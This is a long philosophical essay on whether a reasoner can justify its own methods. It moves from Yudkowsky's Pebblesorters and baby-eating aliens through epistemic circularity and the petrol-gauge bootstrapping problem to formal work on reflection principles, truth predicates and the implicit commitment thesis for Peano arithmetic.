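Yudkowsky's moral version of the argument uses an invented species from his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters care about nothing except building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. An ancient leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later the Pebblesorters realised their mistake and scattered them all, including Biko's original, which consisted of 91 different gems. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. (The product of 19 and 103 is 1957, and 91 is 7 times 13.)

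The Pebblesorters argue, correct themselves and make progress. If someone showed them a mechanical test for primes, and they recognised it as what they had been looking for all along, they would have a reflectively coherent way of making decisions. In Yudkowsky's view, they would still be neither right nor wrong about morality, because they are talking about which numbers are prime. A human who kicks over a heap of 3 pebbles is not disagreeing with them about whether 3 is prime.

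Some readers suggested calling the Pebblesorters' standard "p-right" and the human one "h-right". Yudkowsky rejected the second term because it suggests that an action is right because humans approve of it. He would justify an action by saying that it saves lives, makes people happy or gives them control over their lives, without mentioning being human. He thought humans were lucky to start out caring about such things, but that their caring did not make those things good.

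He warned that the moral case differs greatly from the factual one. Inductors and anti-inductors make conflicting predictions about the same coin, and when it lands, one of them is wrong. But the Pebblesorters have no false beliefs that a moral argument could correct, and if they are missing something, more evidence about the world won't supply it.

The Pebblesorters are comic and mostly harmless when they are not at war. Yudkowsky's short novel *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate his views on the nature of morality, describes a reflective species that does something terrible. In the first of its eight parts, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human spaceship meets a crystalline species whose adults eat nearly all their own children. A parent may have a hundred children, and only one survives. The children can talk, and they scream and protest as the adults catch them.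 The parents love them, and the culture regards overcoming that love as the noblest sacrifice. The aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use one symbol for both "wrong" and "mercy".

The aliens' custom of eating babies began when their ancestors could not feed all their young, and adults punished any parent who tried to spare a child. By the time of the story, the aliens have the technology to limit themselves to one birth but have decided not to. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore describes the baby-eating as part of their morality that they endorse on reflection. The aliens already believe that eating babies is a duty, so the previous section's question about whether a proof could make it one would not trouble them.

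The aliens are intelligent and scientific, and they worked out probability theory. After a last war in which the users of science killed everyone else, they stopped fighting wars because they understood that someone with insufficient data can make a reasonable mistake. Their good reasoning about facts did not change what they valued. When a human officer asks whether the crew could convince the aliens that they are wrong, a colleague says it doesn't work like that. Another adds that success might be worse, because the aliens have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves.

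A story can't show that such minds are possible, only that Yudkowsky could describe them without an obvious contradiction. A philosopher who thinks that morality follows from reason alone, as Kant did, would say that the aliens have stopped reflecting too soon. This objection has some merit, because the custom's purpose was to save the survivors from starvation, and it lost that purpose once the aliens could control births. But people also go on valuing practices that have outlived their original purpose, and can do so even after thinking about it. To reject the custom, the aliens would need some other value that it violates. Their love for their children is the obvious candidate, but they have already considered that love in their moral tradition and decided what to do about it.

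### The umpire's rulebook

The commenter Yvain objected to Yudkowsky's argument with the example of a biased umpire. An umpire who favours one team and says "the runner is out because I say so" is openly partial. He does not become fair by writing his partiality into the rulebook and then saying he only applies the rules. Yudkowsky likewise seems to take human preferences, call them "right", and then insist that he follows what is right and not what humans prefer.

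One reply is to check whether a rule mentions the group it favours. A rule that gives the home team an extra run mentions the team, and its only purpose is to favour that team. A rule against causing pain doesn't mention humans, and it protects animals and aliens too. This test separates some cases of favouritism from moral principles, but it doesn't help against the baby-eaters. Their rule doesn't mention baby-eaters, because they think every intelligent species should eat its young, and most of the aliens in their science fiction do.

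Another reply is that the objection needs a standard of its own. People call the umpire biased because they know what a fair game is and his rulebook does not meet that standard. An objector who can say what is unfair about preferring happiness to prime heaps is already making a moral argument, and Yudkowsky is willing to have that argument. If the complaint is only that some other mind would write a different rulebook, that is true of every rulebook. This reply is better, but it leaves the umpire with no way to tell whether he is the fair one.

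Yvain's comparison leads to the charge that Yudkowsky is a relativist, someone who thinks that what is right depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky denied this, arguing that "right" refers to certain things, such as saving lives, which stay right on every planet, whatever anyone thinks of them. On his account, cruelty would still be wrong if a drug made everyone enjoy it, whereas a relativist would have to say that it had become right for them.

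However, a Pebblesorter could make the same speech. It could say that it wants heaps to be correct, not "p-correct", that correctness does not vary from planet to planet, and that humans are unlucky not to care about it. Each speech is true in the speaker's own language. So Yudkowsky avoids relativism about what is right, but the standard someone means by "right" still depends on their kind of mind.

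This raises a problem that philosophers have studied in a slightly different setting. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet like Earth, where people use the word "good" to guide their actions as we do, but different properties govern their use of it. Most people feel that visitors from Earth would really disagree with the inhabitants about what is good. On a view like Yudkowsky's, the two groups would be talking about different subjects. He could answer that they still disagree about what to do. The human crew and the baby-eaters may not contradict each other when they use their own words for "good", but they cannot both get what they want, because the crew want to save the children that the baby-eaters want to eat.

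The phrase "epistemic gift" differs in meaning from "my own method", though a reader might similarly suspect that it is a flattering name for the same thing. "My own method works" is a different claim for each speaker, but "induction works" is a claim about the world, true or false whoever makes it. Yudkowsky believes that induction works, and he would say that an anti-inductor's corresponding belief is false.

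The gift adds no evidence, though, because an anti-inductor can claim to have one too. Yudkowsky's simple answer was "they're wrong, I'm right." If induction works, he is correct and may even know it, but pointing to the gift wouldn't help anyone who was unsure whether they or the anti-inductor was right.

The theory of evolution gives Yudkowsky more reason to trust his factual beliefs than his moral ones. Creatures that misjudge where the predators are leave fewer descendants, so there is some reason to expect evolved beliefs about predators to be accurate. Having descendants has no similar connection to being right about morality. In the story, natural selection also produced the baby-eaters' morality, because merciful parents were punished. Yudkowsky recognised this, and wrote that the evolution of real friendship seems wonderful only to those who already value friendship.

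### What the comparison with PA+1 supports

Yudkowsky hoped that his attitude to induction made him like PA+1 rather than Self-PA. PA+1 trusts proofs from PA's axioms, not proofs from whatever axioms someone might adopt. Similarly, he trusts induction and the preference for simplicity, and he does not think anti-induction would start to work if he switched to it.

Yudkowsky's trust in induction differs from PA+1's trust in PA in one important respect. PA+1 can safely trust PA because proofs in PA never rely on that trust. Yudkowsky uses induction to conclude that induction is trustworthy, which makes him more like Self-PA, the system that trusts itself. Asked whether he should trust his brain, he answers "Obviously not", because it doesn't always work. He avoids contradiction because he believes only that induction usually succeeds, while Löb's theorem concerns reasoners who hold that everything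 they prove is true.

Even a perfect fit would not give him what he needs. PA+1 is better than Self-PA because it is consistent, but the anti-inductors' problem was never inconsistency. A false system can get the same kind of endorsement that PA gets from PA+1. For example, let B be PA plus the axiom "PA+1 is inconsistent", which is false if PA+1 is consistent. Adding the soundness schema for B gives B+1, which endorses B just as PA+1 endorses PA.

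- B+1 asserts that whatever B proves is true, so it vouches for a system with a false axiom.
- If B proves C, then PA proves "if the extra axiom is true, then C". PA+1 trusts PA's proofs, so everything in B+1 follows from PA+1 together with the extra axiom.
- B+1 could therefore be inconsistent only if PA+1 refuted that axiom. PA+1 would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA+1 is consistent.

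B+1 is consistent and trusts a fixed system instead of itself, but it is still wrong. An anti-inductor could also claim to be "anti-induction+1". PA+1 is trustworthy because PA is, and an inductor similarly has to defend induction by arguing that it is trustworthy itself.

### The petrol gauge

Academic philosophers have discussed the same circle under other names. In 1986 William Alston called it epistemic circularity, and his main example was an argument that our senses are reliable. Someone lists occasions on which they seemed to see a tree and there was a tree, or seemed to hear a bell and there was a bell, and concludes that the senses are usually right. The argument is circular because the person can know that there was a tree only by using their senses. It differs from the ordinary fallacy of assuming what one wants to prove, because the conclusion is not among the premises.

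Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, as long as the senses are in fact reliable and nobody has to establish this before relying on them. He saw that people who consult crystal balls could make a similar argument. They would list what the ball had shown them, look into it again to confirm each item, and conclude that crystal balls are reliable. According to Alston, their argument fails because crystal balls are unreliable, not because of its form.

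Jonathan Vogel gave the problem a memorable example in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, although she has never had any evidence that it works. One day it reads "half". She concludes that the tank is half full. She can also see that the gauge reads "half", so she notes that it was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Suppose that it is actually stuck:

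| Day | Petrol in the tank | Gauge | What Roxanne believes | Her note about the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Full | Half | Half | Correct |
| Wednesday | Half | Half | Half | Correct |
| Friday | Nearly empty | Half | Half | Correct |

Roxanne's record is perfect, but it would have been perfect with any gauge. Philosophers call it bootstrapping to infer from such a record that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used this example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge works, the theory implies that she knows what it reads and how much petrol she has, and that each of her notes is knowledge too. It seems to follow that she can learn that the gauge is reliable without ever testing it.

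Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty is much more general and affects every theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. A theory could instead require them to know this first. But they would then need a second source to check the first, and the same requirement would apply to the second, so it is hard to see how anyone could begin.

Roxanne's procedure gives her no evidence that the gauge works, but checking it with a dipstick would. Suppose she thinks at first that the gauge is as likely to work as not, and that a working gauge matches the dipstick 90% of the time and a broken one 30% of the time. Each match triples the odds that the gauge works, so three matches raise them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. A mismatch would divide the odds by seven. When she compares the gauge with a belief she got from the gauge, they match every time,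 whether or not it works, so even three hundred matches leave the odds unchanged.

Yudkowsky's record of successes for induction is better evidence than Roxanne's notes. Someone who predicts by induction that the sun will rise then looks to see whether it did, and this separate source could have shown the prediction to be wrong. The reasoning becomes circular only later, when the person infers from past successes that induction will keep succeeding. Roxanne's evidence is worthless even before she makes that inference.

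Checks on moral judgements are weaker. People can test the factual claims behind them, such as the baby-eaters' belief that no species could become civilised without eating its young, which the arrival of the human ship refutes. But to test whether eating children is good, the baby-eaters would have to compare that judgement with their other moral judgements, which grew out of the same instinct.

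### Methods that recommend themselves

David Lewis asked in 1971 what happens when we use inductive methods to estimate how accurate inductive methods are. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind. He compared a method that ranks a rival above itself to a consumer magazine that readers could hardly trust completely because it tells them to buy a different one.

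Lewis did not think immodesty was enough. He calculated that, under certain assumptions, only one method in a family that Rudolf Carnap had described was immodest. Sometimes that method was the rule of expecting future proportions to match the observed ones exactly. Anyone who followed that rule and saw a coin land heads once would be certain that it would land heads again. Lewis concluded that something was wrong with the assumptions, not that people should adopt the rule.

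A simple calculation shows how cheap self-recommendation can be. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of q, and the penalty is the square of the distance between q and what happens, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Someone who thinks the probability of heads is p will expect a forecast of q to have this penalty:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so all such forecasters expect their own forecast to do best. After nine heads in a row, an inductor might give the next head a probability of 10/11 and an anti-inductor 1/11. Each expects a penalty of about 0.08 for their own forecast and 0.75 for the other's, so self-approval on this measure can't distinguish the two.

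Logic has the same problem. Susan Haack showed in 1976 that someone can defend an invalid rule by using it. Modus ponens is the rule that allows us to infer B from "if A then B" and A. Haack considered a rule she called modus morons, which infers A from "if A then B" and B. With this rule, the fact that all dogs are animals would prove that a cat is a dog, since a cat is an animal. Its defender can argue as follows:

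1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that B is true. We want to show that A is true.
2. Since B is true, it is also the case that if "if A then B" is true, then B is true.
3. By the meaning of "if", if A is true, then whenever "if A then B" is true, B is true.
4. Line 3 has the form "if A is true, then X", and line 2 is X. So, by modus morons, A is true.

The usual defence of modus ponens has the same structure, since its last step uses modus ponens. Both defences use the rule they are defending, although neither has a premise stating that the rule is valid. Paul Boghossian calls such arguments rule-circular. In *Knowledge of Logic* (2000) he argued that a rule-circular argument can justify modus ponens, because people have to be disposed to reason by modus ponens in order to understand "if". They cannot first understand the word and then decide whether to trust the rule, so it is not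 irresponsible of them to use it without a prior justification. This reasoning does not extend to modus morons, because people can understand "if" without using that rule.

This excludes modus morons but allows rules that someone invents to define a new word. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose meaning consists entirely of two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Anyone who uses it can get from "snow is white" to "the moon is made of cheese" in two steps. Boghossian answered that "tonk" has no coherent meaning, and in later work he also excluded concepts that are defective in less obvious ways. But he has to reason with "if" to say which concepts are defective.

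Timothy Williamson questioned whether understanding "if" requires people to accept modus ponens. The logician Vann McGee plainly understood the word, whether or not he was right about the apparent counterexample to the rule that he published in 1985. Before the 1980 American election, opinion polls made it reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. The Republicans in the race were Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, so if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. From these premises, modus ponens gives "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". That was not reasonable to believe, because Jimmy Carter was running a clear second.

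Boghossian's defence would not help Yudkowsky much even if it succeeded, because the anti-inductors seem to understand "tomorrow" and "probably" quite well, and the baby-eaters understand what a child is.

### Checks that could come out negative

The petrol gauge example suggests a way to separate reflection from self-endorsement. In 2010 Michael Titelbaum called a procedure like Roxanne's a no-lose investigation, because it can support the hypothesis but never count against it. A reasoner's examination of its own method would then have value only if it could have counted against the method. Roxanne's notes fail this test, as does a slip reading "Trust me", but a dipstick passes because its reading could contradict the gauge.

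Yudkowsky's reflection passes this test too. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he considers what would happen if the future stopped resembling the past even at the most stable levels observed. He says he would probably be dead, because his brain depends on chemistry, but if he somehow survived, he would have to start questioning induction. He treats the Bible's claim to be the word of God the same way. That claim would deserve attention if the book had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, but the book's errors count against all its claims, including this one.

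Unfortunately, anti-induction also passes, because the anti-inductors' check of their own method could have come out negative. They approve of the method because it has always failed. If it began to succeed, then by their own rule they should expect the successes to stop, and they would lose their reason for trusting it just when everyone else would start to take them seriously.

A stronger test could require that the check be more likely to come out negative if the method is bad than if it is good. The dipstick meets this requirement because a broken gauge often disagrees with it. But to apply the stronger test to induction, we need to know what to expect from a bad method in future. An inductor expects a bad method to go on failing, while an anti-inductor thinks a long run of failures is the best sign a method could have. Each of them passes the test by their own standards, and the test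 doesn't provide any other standards to judge them by.

The Pebblesorters also pass this test. Their methods led them to condemn heaps of 91 that they had once admired, and those methods are good at detecting heaps that are not prime. A moral tradition that has admitted serious errors has therefore shown that it responds to something, but we can't use the test to determine whether that thing is morality.

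A method can be good even if its assessment of itself could not have come out negative. For example, a defence of modus ponens that uses modus ponens is bound to favour the rule. At most, this shows that the defence adds no support for modus ponens, which is no reason to stop using it.

Another test is whether the support comes from somewhere else, as it does with the dipstick or with surveyors who work separately. Touch can check sight, and other people can check one's memory. Alston wrote in 1991 that the senses give themselves significant support in this way, because they let us make predictions that come true and find out how eyes and ears work and why they are usually accurate. A practice chosen at random would be unlikely to do as well. This is probably the most useful test for any particular method, but it can't be used on all of one's methods at once, because nothing is left to check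 them with. It can also mislead when the sources share a hidden cause, as when all five surveyors carry compasses with the same fault. If a human community evolved or was brought up to share a moral blind spot, its members' agreement would be little better as evidence than the agreement of the four copied maps.

The most direct test is to ask whether a mistaken reasoner could offer the same grounds. "It is my method" fails because anyone can say it. "It has predicted eclipses to the minute" does much better because anti-inductors have no such record, though they will reply that the inductors' record makes the next eclipse doubtful. If the test requires grounds that nobody could use against the method in this way, induction fails, and so does everything else. If it requires only that mistaken reasoners lack those grounds in fact, induction passes, but the baby-eaters can still say that their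 experience of the sacrifice shows them it is good and that humans lack this experience.

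## Arguments that using a system commits one to its soundness

Most mathematicians who trust PA would defend it with an argument about its axioms and rules, not with its record of success. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA is true of the natural numbers.
2. Every rule of PA leads from true statements to true statements.
3. So if all the lines before a given line of a proof are true, that line is true too.
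4. By induction on the length of the proof, every line is true, including the last.

It follows that every theorem of PA is true, and since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so this argument must use something PA lacks. It uses a notion of truth that covers all arithmetical statements at once, and induction on a property involving that notion.

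### What the soundness argument needs

Tarski's theorem rules out defining this notion of truth within arithmetic. Suppose some formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true statements. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence D equivalent to "the code of D does not satisfy True". D would then be true exactly when its code did not satisfy True, which is exactly when D was not true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

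Logicians therefore add a new symbol T, for "is true", and give it axioms. To avoid Tarski's contradiction, they apply these axioms only to statements that do not contain T. The diagonal lemma still produces a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true, but that sentence contains T, so the axioms do not apply to it.

The simplest axioms for truth have the form "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4", with one for each arithmetical statement. They are too weak for the soundness argument. Any single proof uses only finitely many of them, so we can replace the truth predicate in that proof with an arithmetical formula that deals with just those statements. The axioms therefore add no new arithmetical theorems to PA. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, point out that the axioms also can't prove that modus ponens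 always preserves truth, only that it does so for statements up to some fixed complexity.

Stronger axioms specify how the truth of a statement depends on the truth of its parts. For example, "not-A" is true exactly when A is not true, and "for every x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for each number n. If we add these compositional axioms to PA and allow induction on statements containing T, the soundness argument becomes a formal proof. The resulting theory proves that every theorem of PA is true, and so proves PA's consistency and the soundness schema for PA.

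If we keep the compositional axioms but allow induction only on statements without T, the argument fails at step 4. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that this theory proves no arithmetical theorems beyond PA's, even with an added axiom that all of PA's axioms are true. For a particular ten-line proof, the theory can show one line at a time that all ten lines are true. But it can't extend this to proofs of every length, because that requires induction on "the first n lines are true", which contains T.

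### The implicit commitment thesis

Someone who follows the whole soundness argument accepts more than PA. According to the implicit commitment thesis, they were already committed to more than PA, because anyone who accepts a system is committed to its soundness, even though the system does not prove it.

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) traces the idea that using a system commits one to its soundness through the work of several logicians. In 1968 Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy described a reflection principle as a formal assertion that a system is sound. In 1991 Feferman wrote of generating ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

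The thesis is appealing because denying it seems strange. If a mathematician asserted every axiom of PA and relied on its rules, but said that PA might well prove something false, her colleagues would ask which axiom or rule she doubted. If she doubted none of them, it would be hard to see what she meant.

However, being committed to PA's soundness does not give her evidence for it. If accepting PA commits her to its soundness, then a good reason to doubt its soundness is also a reason to stop accepting PA. The logician Jean-Yves Girard denied that reflecting on a system one accepts has any value as a source of knowledge, because such reflection depends on prior agreement about which axioms and rules to believe.

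Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, tries to show that the commitment comes with a justification. He calls a statement mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and he argues from two premises:

- It is certain that if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds.
- If it is certain that A implies B, and A is certain, then B is certain.

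If the axioms are certain, then "if φ is provable from the axioms, then φ" is also certain. Brauer gives Robinson arithmetic as an example of a system whose axioms are certain. It has a few simple axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, but no induction.

This argument is meant to avoid relying on a theory of truth. It does so for Robinson arithmetic, which has finitely many axioms that we can join into one statement. PA has infinitely many, and no single statement of arithmetic amounts to "all the axioms of PA hold", so a truth predicate seems to be needed. The first premise also contains most of the conclusion, because it already assumes that hypothetical proofs can be trusted if the axioms hold. The premise is still very plausible, since rejecting it would mean taking seriously the possibility that correct logical steps lead from truths to a falsehood.

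Brauer adds that the person must grasp the system under a description they recognise as covering things they accept. This excludes the machine that prints PA's axioms while testing Goldbach's conjecture.

Brauer's argument doesn't extend to systems that people believe on weaker grounds. An author may have good reason to believe each sentence in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. He also notes that a similar argument for ordinary justification would need a notion of justification so strong that nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Frege presumably had some justification for his axioms before Russell showed him that they were inconsistent.

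### Positions that stop at a system

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that a person can have a coherent reason to accept a system without that reason also being a reason to accept anything beyond it. He called systems that can be accepted in this way epistemically stable.

One of his examples is finitism, the view that the only secure mathematics concerns finite objects that one can construct step by step. William Tait argued in 1981 that finitist mathematics is exactly what Primitive Recursive Arithmetic (PRA) can prove. PRA has functions computed by repeating simpler operations, such as addition and exponentiation, but its induction is much more limited than PA's.

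Kreisel and Lévy had shown that reflection would take a finitist far beyond PRA, even starting from Elementary Arithmetic (EA), which is weaker than PRA. Suppose that 0 has some property φ, and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. We can derive φ(1,000) from this by applying modus ponens 1,000 times, and EA can prove that there is a similar derivation for every number. By uniform reflection, we can then conclude that every number has the property. This works for any φ that arithmetic can express, so EA with uniform reflection has all of PA's induction, and a finitist who accepted EA with uniform reflection would have to accept PA.

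Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures all the arithmetical truths we can perceive directly from the structure of the natural numbers. On this view, seeing that PA is consistent requires further concepts, such as that of a formal proof. Nicolai and Piazza add the case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that exponentiation always produces a number. They show that adding uniform reflection for pure logic, with no arithmetical axioms, to a system that meets Nelson's standards yields all of PA, including the claim about exponentiation that Nelson doubted.

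These cases are a serious problem for the claim that everyone who accepts a system must accept uniform reflection for it. They are less of a problem for Brauer, who defends only the soundness schema, because by the same reasoning as for PA+1, every instance of that schema for EA follows from EA and true Goldbach-type statements, which together are not enough to derive PA's induction.

Brauer also replies that a finitist can accept each axiom of PRA as it comes up without ever accepting PRA as a whole. According to Tait, a finitist has no general concept of a function, and so can't understand the description that covers all of PRA's axioms. If this is right, the finitist accepts each actual proof without forming any view about PRA's hypothetical ones, much like a reasoner whose mathematics is exactly PA.

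Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, allowing that an intelligent animal might grasp PA's axioms and reason with them without having the general concept of a proof, and that accepting PA would not commit such an animal to PA's soundness. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures, including people, that have the concept or can at least acquire it. The restriction seems reasonable, but it means the commitment comes from accepting PA together with an understanding of proof, not from accepting PA alone.

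### A minimal core of commitment

Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples but keep a version of the thesis. They think everyone who accepts a system is committed to what they call its semantic core, which consists of the compositional axioms for truth and the statement that all the system's non-logical axioms are true. Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts the system. Someone with Isaacson's view may have none, whereas Feferman's view also allows induction on statements containing T and leads to much stronger systems.

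By Leigh's theorem, the core adds no arithmetical theorems to PA, and the same holds for PRA, so neither Isaacson nor the finitist has to accept any new arithmetic. Nicolai and Piazza conjecture that this is also true for the weaker system that suits Nelson.

The core is safe because it omits the soundness argument's conclusion that PA's theorems are true. Although it includes the claim that PA's axioms are true, it gives no reason to trust an unseen proof. Nicolai and Piazza acknowledge that even adding the claim that everything provable in pure logic is true would make the core too strong, because the consistency of PA would follow.

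A further difficulty is that the core depends on how we list the axioms. For every number n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Adding all these statements to PA's list of axioms leaves its theorems unchanged. But the core then includes the claim that all the added axioms are true, which by the compositional axioms implies that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. So the core of the relisted system proves that PA is consistent, although the core of the usual one does not.

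In a 2019 seminar, Łełyk described a family of such theories, each with a different list of sentences that is equivalent to PA and an axiom that everything on the list is true. Nicolai and Piazza could reply that someone who accepts PA under its usual description need not accept the longer list as a list of axioms. That reply fits Brauer's requirement about descriptions, but it makes the commitment depend on how the theory is presented as well as on its content.

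### Two axioms for commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, reach a stronger conclusion by treating such relistings as harmless. They don't say what a commitment is. They lay down two conditions that commitments should meet, having introduced both in an earlier paper:

- **Invariance:** if there is an efficient method for turning any proof in one system into a proof in another, and a very weak arithmetic can verify that it works, then the second system carries all the commitments of the first.
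- **Reflection:** if a very weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system commits one to "for every x, φ(x)".

Invariance alone adds nothing, since we could take the commitments of a system to be just its theorems. Reflection alone also adds no new theorems to an ordinary system such as PA. But together they imply uniform reflection. For PA, the proof goes as follows:

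1. Choose a formula φ(x). Since PA can check particular proofs, it proves "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" for every pair of numbers m and n.
2. Make a new list of axioms by adding all these statements to PA.
3. By the second condition, accepting the new list commits one to the general statement: "for every m and n, if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". This is uniform reflection for φ.
4. An efficient method turns proofs from the new list into proofs in PA. By invariance, accepting PA carries the same commitment.

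This argument moves from trust in particular proofs to trust in hypothetical ones. Artemov, with his selector proofs, also starts from trust in particular proofs but goes no further, whereas Łełyk and Nicolai's conditions supply the generalisation that PA cannot prove.

Anyone who wants to accept PA without uniform reflection must therefore reject one of the conditions. Brauer's view gives a reason to doubt invariance, because he thinks a person may be justified in accepting one list of axioms but not another with the same theorems. A finitist could say that the new list is acceptable only to someone who already understands PRA as a whole. But it would be odd for someone who accepts PA and sees how each added axiom follows from it to reject the longer list.

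The two conditions do not require the system to be true. Someone who accepts a false system is committed to its soundness in the same way, so the result is about what accepting PA commits one to and is not a reason to accept it.

### Believing every instance

In *Minimalism and the generalisation problem*, the philosopher Cezary Cieśliński asks what reason someone who accepts only the simplest axioms for truth has to accept general claims about truth that those axioms do not prove. His answer uses a new predicate, "is believable". In his formal theory, everything that the accepted system proves is believable, and so is whatever follows from believable statements by modus ponens. A further rule lets the theory conclude that "for every x, φ(x)" is believable once it has proved that φ(n) is believable for every number n.

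This rule yields uniform reflection in the same way as before. PA proves each statement "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", so each is believable, and by the rule, the general statement is believable too.

"Believable" has to mean more than "likely" for the rule to be safe. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is very likely to lose, but it isn't likely that they all will. The arithmetical statements have stronger support, because each one has a proof. But those proofs are a good reason to believe the general statement only if we already trust the system they belong to.

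The theory would become inconsistent if it contained the axiom "if A is believable, then A" for every A, including statements about believability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N equivalent to "N is not believable". If N were believable, the axiom would give N, and so N would not be believable. The theory would therefore prove that N is not believable, and so prove N. But the theory has a rule that whatever it proves is believable, so N would also be believable, which is a contradiction. Halbach uses the same argument to show that a system cannot contain its own soundness schema. The argument needs fewer assumptions than Löb's theorem, but it shows only that the whole schema is impossible, not which instances cause the inconsistency.

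Cieśliński's theory avoids this because it never asserts that believable statements are true. Instead, the person using the theory follows a rule of accepting a statement once the theory proves it believable, which is like the rule of inferring C after proving □C. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) analyses the theory's strength in detail and argues that the formal results favour it over its main competitors. Formal results can show which reflection principles the theory makes believable, but whether anyone ought to believe them depends on whether the generalising rule is a good one.

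### Entitlement without evidence

If every reason for trusting PA relies on something at least as doubtful as PA, people may need to trust it without a reason, and some philosophers argue that they can. *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) associates the idea with Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright. For Burge, someone is entitled to a belief when they have a right to hold it without having a reason for it, whereas justification requires a reason. He thought that people are entitled to rely on perception, memory and deduction.

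Wright's version concerns what he calls cognitive projects, such as measuring a room or investigating a crime. A project presupposes a claim if doubting the claim would mean doubting that the project was worth doing. A person measuring a room presupposes that the tape measure isn't stretching. Wright held that we are entitled to a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) calls this entitlement a warrant that does not come from evidence. He begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the hinges must stay put if the door is to turn.

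Leon Horsten's *On reflection* (2021) makes an argument of this kind about Peano arithmetic (PA). Using PA to find out about numbers presupposes that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove every statement. Any proof of PA's consistency needs assumptions beyond PA. Horsten concludes that someone who uses PA and notices this presupposition can have a warranted belief in PA's consistency without having justified it. The same argument does not automatically support the stronger soundness schema.

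Halbach calls this a sleight of hand. He says he would not accept it in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof, because such proofs are not trivial and people have made bad mistakes even in stating the rules of logic. His objection is a good reason to ask for a proof when one is available. It is less clear that the objection refutes Horsten, because the soundness proof uses induction and a notion of truth, and someone could ask what entitles us to those.

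Another problem, raised by Brauer, is that a system might be inconsistent even though its shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. People could use such a system successfully for centuries, so their project would not have depended on its consistency.

The soundness proof may not give anyone a new reason to trust PA either. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, compares it with a puzzle about perception. Someone sees a red wall and concludes that it is not a white wall under red lights. Liberals hold that seeing the wall justifies believing it is red, even without a prior reason to rule out trick lighting, so the person can learn something new from the argument. Conservatives hold that the person needed such a reason before trusting their eyes, so the argument adds nothing. Similarly, the soundness argument can give us a reason to think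 PA's axioms consistent only if we can be justified in accepting them before we have one. Otherwise, it only gives us back an assumption we needed at the start.

Entitlement can also apply to axioms about truth. In *Hypatia's silence*, Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai use Wright's theory to argue that one notion of truth can help justify mathematical claims. Under this notion, calling a statement true amounts to asserting it. The notion also applies to statements that contain the word "true". To avoid Tarski's contradiction, they have to give up classical logic for statements about truth.

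Of all these views, entitlement comes closest to self-endorsement. Until Russell's letter, Frege had no sufficient reason to doubt his axioms, and his project presupposed that they were consistent. On Wright's conditions, he seems to have been as entitled to believe in their consistency as anyone is to believe in PA's. That may be the right verdict on Frege, because entitlement concerns whether a belief is reasonable, and a reasonable belief can be false. But it means that being entitled to trust a system is not a sign that the system is trustworthy. Entitlement to PA's consistency still doesn't produce the contradiction in Self-PA, because the person trusts PA, not PA together with that trust.

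### Repeating the step

A person who accepts PA and then its soundness accepts PA+1, and whatever argument led them there seems to apply again to PA+1. Halbach includes this repetition in his statement of the thesis. Brauer holds that if PA is certain, then so are PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Łełyk and Nicolai proved that their framework supports repeating uniform reflection through every stage below ω², that is, through infinitely many stages, then infinitely many more, any finite number of times. They conjecture that the repetition can continue to at least ω^ω. At every stage, the person trusts a system that was fully defined before they trusted it.

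The ordinals that number the stages also need justification. Feferman addressed this by allowing a stage only after an earlier stage had proved that the ordering leading up to it has no infinite descending chain. This requirement prevents the circular support that his completeness theorem permits. The logician Cantini objects that ordinals come from outside arithmetic, so someone who uses them must show that they are already implicit in what a person who accepts arithmetic knows.

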